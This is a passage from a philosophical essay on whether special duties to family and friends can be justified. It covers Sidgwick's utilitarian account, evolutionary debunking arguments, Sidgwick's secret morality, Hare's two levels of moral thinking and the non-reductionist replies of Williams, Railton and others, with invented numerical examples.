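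Sidgwick's own account of moral error fits the racial claim well, although he doesn't make the connection. He said that a mistaken moral feeling is often a useful one that people have exaggerated, kept after it stopped being useful, or extended "by mistaken analogy" to cases where it doesn't belong. Special care for one's children is useful because they depend on it. Someone who ranks all human beings by their affinity to himself extends that care to people who merely resemble him.

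Anyone who rejects the claim that we owe more to people of our own race can't keep the other special duties merely because they seem obvious, since many people have found racial duties obvious too. Duties to one's children survive because they have good grounds apart from seeming obvious. Duties to fellow-countrymen are less certain, because people in the same country share laws and institutions but most of them will never meet.

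### Hooker on the argument from common sense

Sidgwick also took the agreement between utilitarianism and common-sense morality as a reason to accept utilitarianism. Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, finds a coherentist element in this argument, meaning that it treats beliefs as supporting one another when they fit together. But if limited sympathy has distorted common opinion, agreement with common opinion supports a theory less.

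Sidgwick could answer that he also explained where common sense and utilitarianism disagree. If common sense goes wrong mostly where people know little or care little about those affected, then even its errors count somewhat in favour of his theory. But he would need a way to identify the errors without assuming that utilitarianism is true. He might be able to use cases in which people gave up a rule after learning more about its effects.

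Hooker also thinks common-sense morality is more appealing if its principles state pro tanto considerations, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed. Sidgwick had complained that nobody could say how far parents' duties extend. On the pro tanto reading, a father has a reason to help his son and another to help a starving orphan, and he has to judge which is stronger. In a later essay, *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker says Sidgwick's discussion suffers from lacking this idea, which W. D. Ross introduced after Sidgwick's death.

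This answers the complaint about vagueness, though Sidgwick would say that the father still has no principle for weighing the two reasons. It also doesn't show which considerations are genuine, since a racist could also say that race is only one consideration among several.

### Evolutionary doubts about partiality

Sidgwick explained moral feelings mainly by experience and tradition. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, draw on his work to answer an evolutionary challenge to ethics. Their main target is egoism, the view that each person should pursue only his own good, but critics also apply the argument to special duties, as its authors do. It runs roughly as follows:

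1. Evolution would lead people to believe that they owe more to their kin, whether or not this is true.
2. Evolution would not lead them to believe that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on this belief usually leaves a person with fewer surviving descendants.
3. When two widely held intuitions conflict and only one has an explanation unconnected with its truth, we have reason to trust the other.
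4. So we have reason to trust the impartial intuition over the partial one.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth, so saving that many relatives would preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) would expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, for kin, for people who return favours, and for others in a small group of perhaps 200, but not for strangers who can offer nothing in return.

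An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit every belief. Our ability to do arithmetic evolved too, but that doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that bad arithmetic wouldn't have helped our ancestors survive, whereas a false moral belief might have. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

Hooker doubts that evolution explains common-sense partiality so neatly. He imagines Jack, who can give a large benefit to his very old mother or a small one to his 33-year-old daughter. According to common sense, he should help his mother, other things being equal, but only his daughter is likely to pass on his genes.

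Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that impartial benevolence also requires Jack to help his mother, because she would benefit more. To show that a partial belief escapes the argument, Hooker would have to add a stranger who would gain more than she would, and claim that Jack should still choose his mother. They also suggest that we hold that belief because we learn our morals from parents and elders, who have an interest in our favouring them. This is plausible, but upbringing can explain impartial beliefs too. Hooker suggests that these may have spread through the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god.

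Kahane (2014) raises a deeper objection in *Evolution and Impartiality*. We can't apply the principle that everyone's good matters equally until we know what is good for people. Utilitarians say that pleasure is good and suffering bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. Kahane thinks that if the evolutionary argument discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. If careful reflection can still justify that belief, defenders of partiality can appeal to reflection too.

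De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, this shows only that none has an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a dispute among cult members about why their leader is great. If they learn that they all believe in him because of brainwashing, they should stop believing that he is great at all, rather than resume the argument. Kahane also considers the reply that we can tell that pain is bad simply by feeling it. He answers that knowing what pain is like isn't yet knowing that it is bad, and that feeling would be a different route to moral knowledge from the general power of reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely.

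Crisp (2025) returns to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* in a paper of the same title, and argues that even favouring one's kin can claim to be self-evident. Sidgwick denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer warn that a strong feeling doesn't make a belief true, but Crisp points out that the warning applies equally to universal benevolence. He now finds it undeniable that there is some reason to produce more happiness when other things are equal, which leaves open whether the value of partiality sometimes outweighs that reason.

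The evolutionary argument threatens the view that special duties are basic much more than it threatens Sidgwick's view that they are derived. Even if a mother loves her baby only because that love helped spread her ancestors' genes, the baby still needs her and both still enjoy the love. But Sidgwick's defence depends on happiness being good, so Kahane's objection threatens his defence as much as it threatens de Lazari-Radek and Singer's position.

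### Changing people and changing rules

Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should revise the common rules, but he didn't think they could design a perfect code and adopt it. He argued that if they designed one for people as they are, they would have to take into account the morality those people already have, because an average Englishman without his morality is too hypothetical to be worth writing rules for. An existing rule may also be the best one that people can be made to obey, in which case preaching a better one might weaken the old habit without creating a new one.

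Herbert Spencer hoped to derive rules from the perfect society he thought history was moving towards. Sidgwick doubted that anyone could foresee such a society clearly enough to describe its morality. Even if someone could, its rules might suit us badly, since a perfect society would have no punishment. He thought we might even reach such a society more easily by first moving away from it.

For the same reason, he didn't regard human limits as permanent. He wrote that people's knowledge, intellectual faculties and "the range of their sympathies" are always changing, and that these changes are partly under our control and may greatly increase happiness. When the changes are large enough, the established rules and feelings may have to change too. A man whose grandfather could do nothing for a hungry family abroad may now be able to learn what they need and send it, so a rule to think only of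 his neighbours may no longer be best. But if he cares about that family only a little more than his grandfather would have, a rule to treat them exactly like his own children may still achieve less than a rule to give a tenth of his income.

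## Agents without the ordinary limits: exceptional persons and Hare's archangel

Human nature may improve slowly, but some people already know more than their neighbours or keep their resolutions better. Sidgwick thought common-sense morality suits only "ordinary men in ordinary circumstances". He wanted utilitarians to work out how far unusual people should be exempt from it, and noted that others had claimed exemptions for men of genius, men with intense emotions, and men with unusual prudence and self-control.

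A doctor who has run relief work abroad for thirty years might qualify as an exceptional person. She can predict what a hundred pounds will do for a family overseas almost as well as what it will do for her own son, and she reliably does what she decides to do. Most parents can do neither, which is one reason for a rule that parents should provide for their own children first. If she follows the rule as strictly as her neighbours do, she may do less good than she could.

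The man with intense emotions is a different case, because strong feelings don't free anyone from a human limit. A poet who says he finds family life unbearable may ask to be excused from supporting his children, but nothing about his temperament suggests that he would do more good with the money.

### Exceptions and finer rules

Sidgwick pointed out that many apparent exceptions to a rule are in fact more detailed rules. His example is a man who lies when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. Lies usually harm the people who believe them and weaken trust in general. But here keeping the truth from the questioner is useful, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, that only helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so a utilitarian should want every voter to be free to lie about this. The doctor could claim the same kind of exception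 if she were willing to let anyone with her knowledge and reliability give as much abroad as she does.

Sometimes, though, an act does good only because most people won't do the same. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Sidgwick's example is celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, the human race would die out, and he thought a utilitarian would have to regard that as the greatest crime conceivable. Yet nobody blames a man for staying single, because plenty of other people will marry.

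Sidgwick thought this reasoning was safe for celibacy but not for lying. People want to marry whether or not they think celibacy is permissible. But they avoid lying largely because they feel it is wrong, and this feeling would fade if everyone agreed that people could lie whenever they liked.

He didn't apply the distinction to families, but it matters there too. Most parents would still love their children even if they knew that a few exceptional people were free to put strangers first. Visiting a disagreeable uncle who once paid one's school fees depends much more on a sense of duty, so openly exempting people from duties of gratitude could do more damage.

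### The doctor's neighbours

Sidgwick thought a community of enlightened utilitarians would accept special rules for people with "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". But a more refined rule may not suit the people around the doctor. If she announces that parents may put strangers first when they know enough to do more good that way, many parents will wrongly think they know enough. Sidgwick worried that trying to introduce a more refined rule might do more harm by weakening current morality than good by improving it.

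Sidgwick thought a utilitarian would regard existing morality with "reverence and wonder", as a mechanism that no politician or philosopher could have created. People can modify it gradually but can't replace it all at once. He therefore compared the results of keeping an old rule with the results of *trying* to introduce a new one, which may be much worse than if the new rule worked as intended. For example, some of the doctor's neighbours may stop believing that they must put their children first, but never give anything to strangers.

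People may also copy her even if she says nothing. Suppose her gift does 50 units more good abroad than at home. Ten neighbours follow her example, but they choose badly, and each does 6 units less good than before. Her gift then leaves people 10 units worse off overall.

Sidgwick even thought it could be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to condemn it. He compared this to rebellion. Most people think rebellions are sometimes right, but they also want governments to punish the leaders of failed rebellions severely, because otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Sidgwick thought governments could punish rebels so severely only if many people believed the rebels had done wrong, and not merely misjudged their chances.

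Similarly, the neighbours might do good by blaming the doctor, as the sanction reading of Mill also suggests. A utilitarian who knew the facts couldn't sincerely blame her, but on Sidgwick's view he might have good reason not to defend her.

### Secret morality

How many people copy the doctor depends on how many find out what she is doing. This led Sidgwick to several conclusions that he himself called paradoxical:

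- It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly.
- It may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another.
- It may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly, or even to recommend to a friend.

Sidgwick knew that most people reject these ideas, and he thought this useful because social disapproval can't restrain bad conduct that nobody hears about, and people who hide what they do usually become less truthful. He concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He added that a utilitarian might reasonably want ordinary people to avoid utilitarianism altogether, if its complicated calculations would lead them astray.

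Secrecy would change the doctor's calculation a good deal. If her son never learns that she could have sent him to a better school, he won't be disappointed, and the neighbours won't copy her. But he still goes to the worse school, and she has to deceive the people who trust her most, perhaps for years. She may also find it hard to stay close to her son while deceiving him.

The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. He was comparing Sidgwick's enlightened few to officials who wouldn't explain their governing principles to the people they ruled. A utilitarian can reply that the enlightened few count everyone's happiness equally, but the people they mislead can't check this or object if it's false.

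De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They acknowledge that his view conflicts with how Kant, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and others understand morality, but they think consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They also argue that accepting this helps explain why we should be consequentialists even if we disapprove of some of what the theory implies. Presumably, disapproving of an act can be useful, and worth continuing, without showing that the act was wrong. A reader may recoil from the doctor who deceives her son, and the world may be happier if people react that way to such parents, even if she did the most good she could.

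In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker traces these conclusions to a standard form of act consequentialism, which judges every act by its results and counts blaming, punishing and recommending as acts. The doctor's gift and the recommendation of such gifts are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He also notes that De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. They and their critics therefore disagree mainly about whether a moral theory may allow secrecy in rare cases.

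The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Singer himself practises a kind of secret morality. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he explains Singer's "moral revisionism" as a noble lie. He complains that Singer asks people to give less than his theory requires because he doesn't want to put them off giving. But someone can ask for less without lying, by saying openly that people ought to give more and that he is asking for a tenth of their income because more of them will give it. Sidgwick's harder cases are those in which the rule would stop working if people knew the reason for it.

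### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare (1919–2002) also thought that people need simpler rules than an ideal utilitarian would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his two levels of moral thinking, set out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), as roles that each of us learns to alternate between. Hare therefore didn't divide society into the enlightened and everyone else.

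Hare also differs from Sidgwick in wanting to maximize the satisfaction of people's preferences rather than their happiness (Nakano-Okuno 2011, *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism*). For example, Hare could count a father's preference that his daughter keep the family house after his death, even if this would make nobody happier.

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls the two levels critical and intuitive thinking. In critical thinking, a person looks for a judgement he could accept for every situation exactly like his own, whichever person's position he occupied. Hare argues that the person could then accept only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved, which is also what an act utilitarian would choose.

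In intuitive thinking, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, and feel bad when they break them. Hare gave several reasons why people need such principles. They can't learn very complicated ones, and new situations resemble old ones in important ways. Someone who worked out every choice afresh would be like a driver who had to decide at each moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake. People under stress also "cook" their reasoning, as when a man persuades himself that a lie will help him greatly and harm others very little.

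Hare imagined two extreme characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" (*Moral Thinking*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He sees at once what every possible action would lead to, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole, named after the working class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has plenty of time, so he has to get his principles from other people. Hare thought we all resemble both characters to some extent, at different times.

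The archangel also provides a standard for choosing principles. The best ones lead people who accept them to act as much like an archangel as possible. These principles will sometimes give the wrong answer, and Hare compared them to the rule of always wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one every time, since people don't know beforehand which kind of collision they will have.

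A principle that would work well if people followed it exactly may still do harm if they accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that allows adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. If people applied it correctly, it might do more good than a simple ban. But some would-be seducers are good at convincing themselves that a marriage is over, so a simple ban might do more good in practice.

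Hare wanted people to hold these principles more firmly than rules of thumb, which an engineer or a navigator can depart from without feeling guilty. He imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards about it. He would be sure that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

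### Loyalty and love

Hare gives a less dramatic example about family and friendship. He has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford. A lifelong friend from Australia then turns up for the afternoon and wants Hare to show him and his wife round the colleges. Hare thinks he ought to keep his promise and also ought to show his friend the colleges.

To choose between them, he has to think about the afternoon from everyone's position. If the children can go on the river tomorrow and the friend can't come back, he should probably take his friend round the colleges. But Hare thought that a man who could break his promise to his children without feeling at all bad about it would be morally worse than most of us.

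The same reasoning supports parental love. In a passage quoted in the memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare* (2004), Hare wrote that mutual love and affection, "without which our life would have few joys", require the right dispositions. A father who decided again each morning whether to care about his daughter wouldn't have such a disposition. So people have good reason to raise their children to be loyal, even though loyal people will sometimes do less good than an archangel would. How exclusive this loyalty should be depends on how often it leads people to do harm. If loyal fathers regularly left strangers to drown, people should teach their children a less exclusive loyalty.

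Williams objected that nobody can combine the two levels in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that our moral responses are "a way of seeing the situation", not just a mechanism for producing good results. A person can't see a situation that way while treating his own dispositions merely as means to satisfying everyone's preferences. A father at his daughter's sickbed sees her as someone he must help, not as one of many people with equal claims whom he has a useful tendency to favour.

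Hare anticipated this kind of objection in *Moral Thinking*, where he pointed out that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training all at once. According to the encyclopedia, this comparison works for rules of thumb, which the commander can drop when they stop helping him to win. But the father is supposed to stay loyal even when he suspects that his loyalty does less good this time.

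Many people avoid the problem by thinking at different levels on different occasions. A woman may help her school board agree on a fair way of allocating places one day and help her own son with his homework the next. She would find it much harder to keep the two levels separate if the board's rule excluded her son.

### Whether an archangel would be partial

Hare's archangel resembles what philosophers call an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and has no bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma about whether such an observer should be loyal to her country. If she is loyal, people from other countries may not accept her as a moral example, but if she is above loyalty, it is hard to see how she could be an example to anyone.

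An ideal observer usually judges other people's situations from outside. But an archangel could also be someone's father. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. An archangel can find the best act in every case without relying on learned principles.
2. Human beings need partial principles because they can't do this.
3. So an archangel needs no partial principles.
4. So an archangel shows no partiality.

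Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because someone can favour his daughter without having a principle that tells him to. The archangel has to consider that his daughter loves and relies on him, along with everything else that affects people's happiness. These facts may often lead him to put her first.

In this invented example, a father has a hundred free evenings. Each evening he spends at home gives his daughter 8 units of happiness, and each evening he spends out helping a stranger gives the stranger 12. His daughter doesn't mind if he is away for up to 20 evenings, but beyond that she stops relying on him and loses a further 600 units.

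| The father's evenings | Happiness produced |
|---|---|
| At home for all 100 | 100 × 8 = 800 |
| Out for 20, at home for 80 | 20 × 12 + 80 × 8 = 880 |
| Out for all 100 | 100 × 12 − 600 = 600 |

If the father looked only at how much his help was worth each evening, he would always go out. An archangel would see that he should go out on 20 evenings and spend the other 80 at home, even though a stranger would have gained more from his help on each of those 80. He would favour his daughter most of the time, but somewhat less than a father who never left her. His reasons are still impartial, because he should spend just as many evenings with a neighbour's child if she relied on him in the same way and nobody else could take his place.

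The result depends on the figures. If his daughter would lose only 300 units more by his being away, going out every evening would produce 900, and the archangel should do that. An archangel who had just arrived would have no family or friends relying on him, so he might spend every evening with whoever needed him most. But he still shouldn't call a mother away from her baby whenever a stranger would gain slightly more from her help, because he would have to count what the baby would lose.

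The example also assumes that the daughter is content with a father who stays because he has calculated that staying is best. She may want him to stay because he loves her. Hare said that an archangel wouldn't need good dispositions, but he also thought that mutual love was impossible without the right ones. An archangel may therefore need them to love and be loved, even if he doesn't need them to find the best act.

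If the archangel can change his own character, he might do the most good by becoming a father who sometimes stays at home even when he calculates that going out would do more good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Hare's theory, a utilitarian has to judge ways of thinking, as well as ways of acting, by their results. But the archangel would then have a trait that Hare would presumably call a weakness.

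In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams argued that someone who starts from the ideal observer's view, in which only welfare counts, cannot consistently return to the concerns of "our local ethical life". The example only partly supports him. The archangel can justify much of an ordinary father's conduct by its effects on people. But an ordinary father may think that "she is my daughter" is a sufficient reason in itself, and the archangel can't derive that reason from those effects.

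### Fallen archangels

Hare didn't think philosophy could tell people when to think like archangels and when to think like proles, because that depends on what powers of thought and character each person believes he has. He warned that people who overestimate themselves may end up as "fallen archangels", an allusion to the rebel angels in Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

The father in the example may think he knows exactly how many evenings he can go out before his daughter stops relying on him. If he is right, going out for 20 evenings produces 880 units, 80 more than always staying at home. But if she would stop relying on him after only 15 evenings, it produces 280 units, 520 fewer than staying at home. On these figures, he should go out for 20 evenings only if he is at least 87% sure that he is right. Going out for only five evenings would be less risky, and would produce 820 units if she still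 relied on him.

But being sure isn't enough if he tends to be overconfident. Suppose he feels certain but is right only 70% of the time. If he goes out for 20 evenings, he can expect to produce 0.7 × 880 + 0.3 × 280 = 700 units, 100 fewer than if he always stayed at home. He could discover his overconfidence from his past mistakes, but only if he remembers them honestly.

Intelligence alone doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hare's archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, but a very clever person can still be selfish. A clever man who is bored at home may find persuasive reasons to think that strangers need him more than his family does. Similarly, a man with unusual self-control but ordinary knowledge may carry out a bad plan that a weaker man would have abandoned.

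Sidgwick observed that when a profession or a section of society relaxes a moral rule for its own members, it usually does so for their convenience rather than the good of the community. We should therefore be more suspicious of the poet who wants to stop supporting his children than of the doctor, who gains nothing for herself by giving her money away. But even she may enjoy thinking of herself as exempt from the ordinary rules.

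Other people can help someone notice such mistakes. The doctor's husband may see that their son is unhappier than she realizes, and a colleague may know that her last three projects achieved less than she claims. If she decides that her actions are right only if nobody finds out, she can't ask either of them.

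## Whether special duties rest on relationships themselves

Many philosophers would say that the doctor who sends her money abroad owes her son something simply because he is her son. They can accept everything Mill and Sidgwick said about the good that parents do by favouring their children, and still deny that this good is the reason parents should favour them. On their view, a mother who understood every child's needs, could help any child equally easily and never tired of helping would still owe more to her own.

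Lange calls these philosophers non-reductionists, because they think some special duties don't reduce to anything more basic. Reductionists derive special duties from more general ones, such as keeping promises, repaying benefactors, protecting people one has made vulnerable or, as in Sidgwick's case, doing good to people in general. In *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, Brogaard (2023) defends the non-reductionist position under the name "moral partialism".

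Suppose a man's mother has severe dementia and no longer recognises or expects him. The nurses comfort her as well as he can, and a visit would do slightly more good for the woman in the next bed. The man knows all this for certain, he would find the two visits equally sad, and nobody will ever learn which woman he sat with. None of Sidgwick's grounds favours his mother, yet many people would think he has a reason to sit with her. If they are right, the reason must be that she is his mother.

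A utilitarian can reply that the example, like Sidgwick's desert island, removes the usual good effects of loyalty but not the feelings that go with them, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Non-reductionists also have three arguments against the utilitarian explanation itself.

### One thought too many

In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save either his wife or another person in danger, but not both. Some philosophers would justify him by saying that a man in his situation may save his wife. Williams thought that a man who needed this justification before acting would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would think only that she was his wife.

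*The Alienation Objection*, an online essay on utilitarianism, describes an objection that critics raise against impersonal theories. They argue that people who subordinate all their other motives to a desire for the greater good become alienated from their loved ones and their own projects.

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) gives a less dramatic example. When a friend remarks on how devoted a husband John is, John explains that he knows Anne better than anyone else does, so he knows best what she needs. He adds that his affection makes helping her a pleasure, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. These reasons are close to Sidgwick's, and they may all be true. But Anne might be hurt to hear them, because she may have hoped that John looked after her partly for her own sake.

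People who appeal to duty can sound as distant as utilitarians. In Railton's other example, Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it, that it was the least she could do in return, and that they had agreed to stick together. Helen talks about duty and reciprocity instead of good results, but Lisa may find her just as distant. So a man who saves his wife because marriage gives him a special duty to her may also have one thought too many. Non-reductionists can answer that he needn't think about the duty while saving her, but utilitarians can say the same about the general happiness.

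This is the main utilitarian reply, and it depends on the distinction between what makes an act right and what the agent should be thinking. Some philosophers dislike the gap this leaves between people's motives and the justification for what they do. In a passage that Lange quotes, Simon Keller says it "would be depressing" if people were systematically wrong about their reasons in ordinary cases of partiality. That conclusion could be depressing and still be true. There is a similar gap when people eat because they are hungry, since hunger isn't what makes food good for them.

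*The Alienation Objection* also describes a "subsumption strategy", on which a utilitarian can be motivated partly by direct care for particular people. If John wants everyone to be happy, he already wants Anne to be happy, and he can want it for her sake. This answers the charge that he cares only about total happiness. However, he would have to care about everyone else in the same way, and Anne presumably hoped for a kind of care that he doesn't give everyone.

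Railton also argues that some distance from one's feelings can be good. It can help a grossly overprotective husband, or a parent who favours one child far too much, to see what the other person needs. He calls it "a piece of romanticism" to think that strong affection never needs such correction.

### Duties hostage to circumstance

The second argument is that Sidgwick makes special duties depend on the wrong facts. If a father should favour his daughter because he understands her better and can help her more easily, he loses that reason once he can help strangers just as well. On this view, he could owe her less because a charity had become more efficient, even if nothing about her or their life together had changed.

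A utilitarian can reply that the duty would usually weaken rather than disappear, because the daughter would still love her father and rely on him. These grounds for the duty don't depend on his limits, but they do depend on circumstances, as the case of the mother with dementia shows. Sidgwick accepted this dependence, and a utilitarian can't avoid it.

Railton's remarks about commitment offer a partial defence. A man can be committed to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although he can't put both first when they conflict. Each commitment is direct because it gives him reasons that don't depend on some further aim, even though other reasons can outweigh them. Railton also writes that "contingency is not expendability", pointing out that friendships can be real even though they change when a friend moves far away or grows too predictable.

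This shows that a genuine commitment can depend on circumstances, but it may matter which ones. When two friends grow apart, the friendship ends because of something that happened between them. If one of them ended the friendship because mosquito nets had become cheaper, the other could fairly complain that the reason had nothing to do with her.

Circumstances can also leave people more time for their families. Railton argues that how far consequentialism disrupts someone's life depends on how bad the world is, what other people do and what institutions exist. In a country without organised disaster relief, people everywhere might have to stop what they were doing to help after a flood. If the country had a good public relief service, most of them would only get in its way. People who want more time for their families therefore have a reason to support better institutions, and doing so would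 often do more good than helping on their own.

Non-reductionists can also accept that special duties are sometimes outweighed. In *The scope and limits of partiality*, Jeske (2024) argues that people have fundamental reasons to care for those close to them and for anyone in need, and that the reasons to care for those close to them don't by themselves justify how partial people actually are. On her view, the news about the charity could still change what the father should do by outweighing his reason to help his daughter, whereas on Sidgwick's view it could remove part of that reason.

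Jeske and Sidgwick disagree less in practice than it first appears, since both could tell the father to help a stranger whose need is very great. They disagree most clearly when the effects on happiness are equal or nearly equal. Sidgwick would then see no remaining reason to favour the daughter, while Jeske still would.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

The third argument is that someone who valued a friend only as a means to the general happiness wouldn't really be a friend. Suppose a woman visits an old friend every Sunday because she has worked out that these visits do more good than anything else she could do that afternoon. If she finds someone who would benefit more, she will stop visiting her friend. Sidgwick counted affection among the greatest sources of happiness, but people who think like this may never have the kind of friendship that produces that happiness.

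Railton approaches the problem through the "paradox of hedonism", in which people who aim only at their own happiness often end up less happy than people who care about other things. He compares them to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to concentrate on the game itself. The player comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and plays better. He would have given up the new approach if it hadn't worked, but he isn't pretending to enjoy the game.

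Railton then separates the consequentialist standard from the method of deciding. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should calculate whenever they face a choice, while objective consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged only by their results, however people decide. A sophisticated consequentialist wants to live by the objective standard but isn't committed to any particular way of deciding. He may have reasons not to calculate besides lack of time. A timid employee, for example, may lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise.

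Railton's example is Juan, who is as devoted to Linda as John is to Anne. When a friend remarks on this, Juan says he loves Linda, even likes her, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. The friend then asks about the needier people he could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, but admits that he can't always put his family first.

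Juan's motives meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. He does things for Linda because he loves her, and his concern for the general good only limits the kind of life he is willing to lead. Railton doubts that Juan's answer would sadden Linda the way John's might sadden Anne.

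Railton then makes the case harder. Juan and Linda live in different cities and normally see each other every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. He could instead send the fare to OXFAM to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan knows that this would do more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, his own guilt and any damage to the marriage, but he still goes to see her.

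Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the best character available to him. Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda to send the money, and he might then become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. Railton criticises Sidgwick for writing that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what he believes will most promote happiness. Railton thinks a utilitarian can want people to have characters that sometimes lead them to act in this way. But the two disagree less than this suggests, because Railton also calls Juan's act wrong.

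Common sense would probably permit Juan to visit his wife. Lange points out that Railton's theory doesn't permit people to do less good for the sake of those they love. Under that theory, people should be partial only when partiality is impartially best. Railton can add that calling an act wrong means only that a better one was available, and that whether anyone should blame Juan is a separate question.

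Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has misplaced the problem. They think relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. A woman may have lunch with a colleague every week because she likes him, without thinking about her career. But if she would stop as soon as he could no longer help her career, many people would hesitate to call them friends. Juan's willingness to change his life if it stopped being morally defensible may similarly affect what kind of husband he is.

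Railton had considered a similar objection and replied that a critic would have to show that this particular condition would destroy the relationship, since people often care about each other's moral character. Linda may love Juan partly because he wouldn't want to live in a way he couldn't defend. But she might accept that he would leave her if she became cruel and still mind very much that he would leave her if strangers became needier.

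If the condition does spoil the marriage, Juan might do more good by becoming a husband who would never leave Linda for the sake of strangers. Railton allows for this kind of change. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't use a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but he thinks their old theory would still be true. A utilitarian can say the same about friendship, but must admit that the best friends may be people who reject utilitarianism. Such friends would also lose the check on excessive affection that Godwin wanted people to keep.

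Railton's defence of Juan relies partly on premises about human limits. He says people can regulate and refine their characters only so much, and that biases and errors affect their reasoning. An agent without these limits might be completely devoted to Linda and still send the money on exactly the weekends when it would do more good. For such an agent, Railton would have no reason to recommend a character that sometimes leads to the wrong act. But perhaps no agent can love a person and also set that love aside whenever a calculation requires it. If so, the obstacle is the nature of love, and an agent without human limits would face it too.

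Railton also departs from Mill and Sidgwick by treating several things besides happiness as good in themselves, including knowledge, autonomy and solidarity. He could therefore count the loss of a friendship as bad even if it made nobody less happy. But each friendship would count equally, whoever the friends were. If Juan could save two other couples' marriages by neglecting his own, Railton's view would still favour neglecting it, other things being equal. Non-reductionists think Juan's marriage gives him a reason to look after it that outsiders don't have.

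### Projects, relationships or individuals

Philosophers who think people have such reasons disagree about where those reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three main accounts, based on projects, relationships and individuals, and says that none is generally accepted.

Williams based partiality on what he called ground projects, the commitments that help make someone who he is. He thought a person who gave these up might have no reason to be moral, or even to go on living. A father may therefore favour his daughter because bringing her up is part of what gives his life meaning. This account applies only to an agent who has lasting aims of his own that shape a large part of his life, not just passing wants and preferences.

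The projects account is better at explaining why the father may favour his daughter than why he must. Someone whose project is playing the drums, to use Lange's example, can give it up without wronging anybody, but a father can't give up his daughter in the same way. Some defenders reply that parents and children have a joint project, which can create duties. Others use projects only to explain permissions and base the duties on something else, such as how vulnerable the child is to her father's choices. Sidgwick can give this second reply too.

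On the relationships account, the tie between two people gives each of them reasons to care for the other. Niko Kolodny thinks that personal relationships are valuable for their own sake and that this value grounds special duties. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake involves seeing it as a reason to do things for the friend. Jeske and T. M. Scanlon think relationships can give people reasons directly, rather than through the value of the relationship. All of these versions apply only to an agent who has the right kind of relationship with someone.

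One objection to basing special duties on relationships is that a father at his sick daughter's bedside is thinking about her, not about their relationship. Defenders answer that the relationship can explain why he should look after her while she remains the person he cares about.

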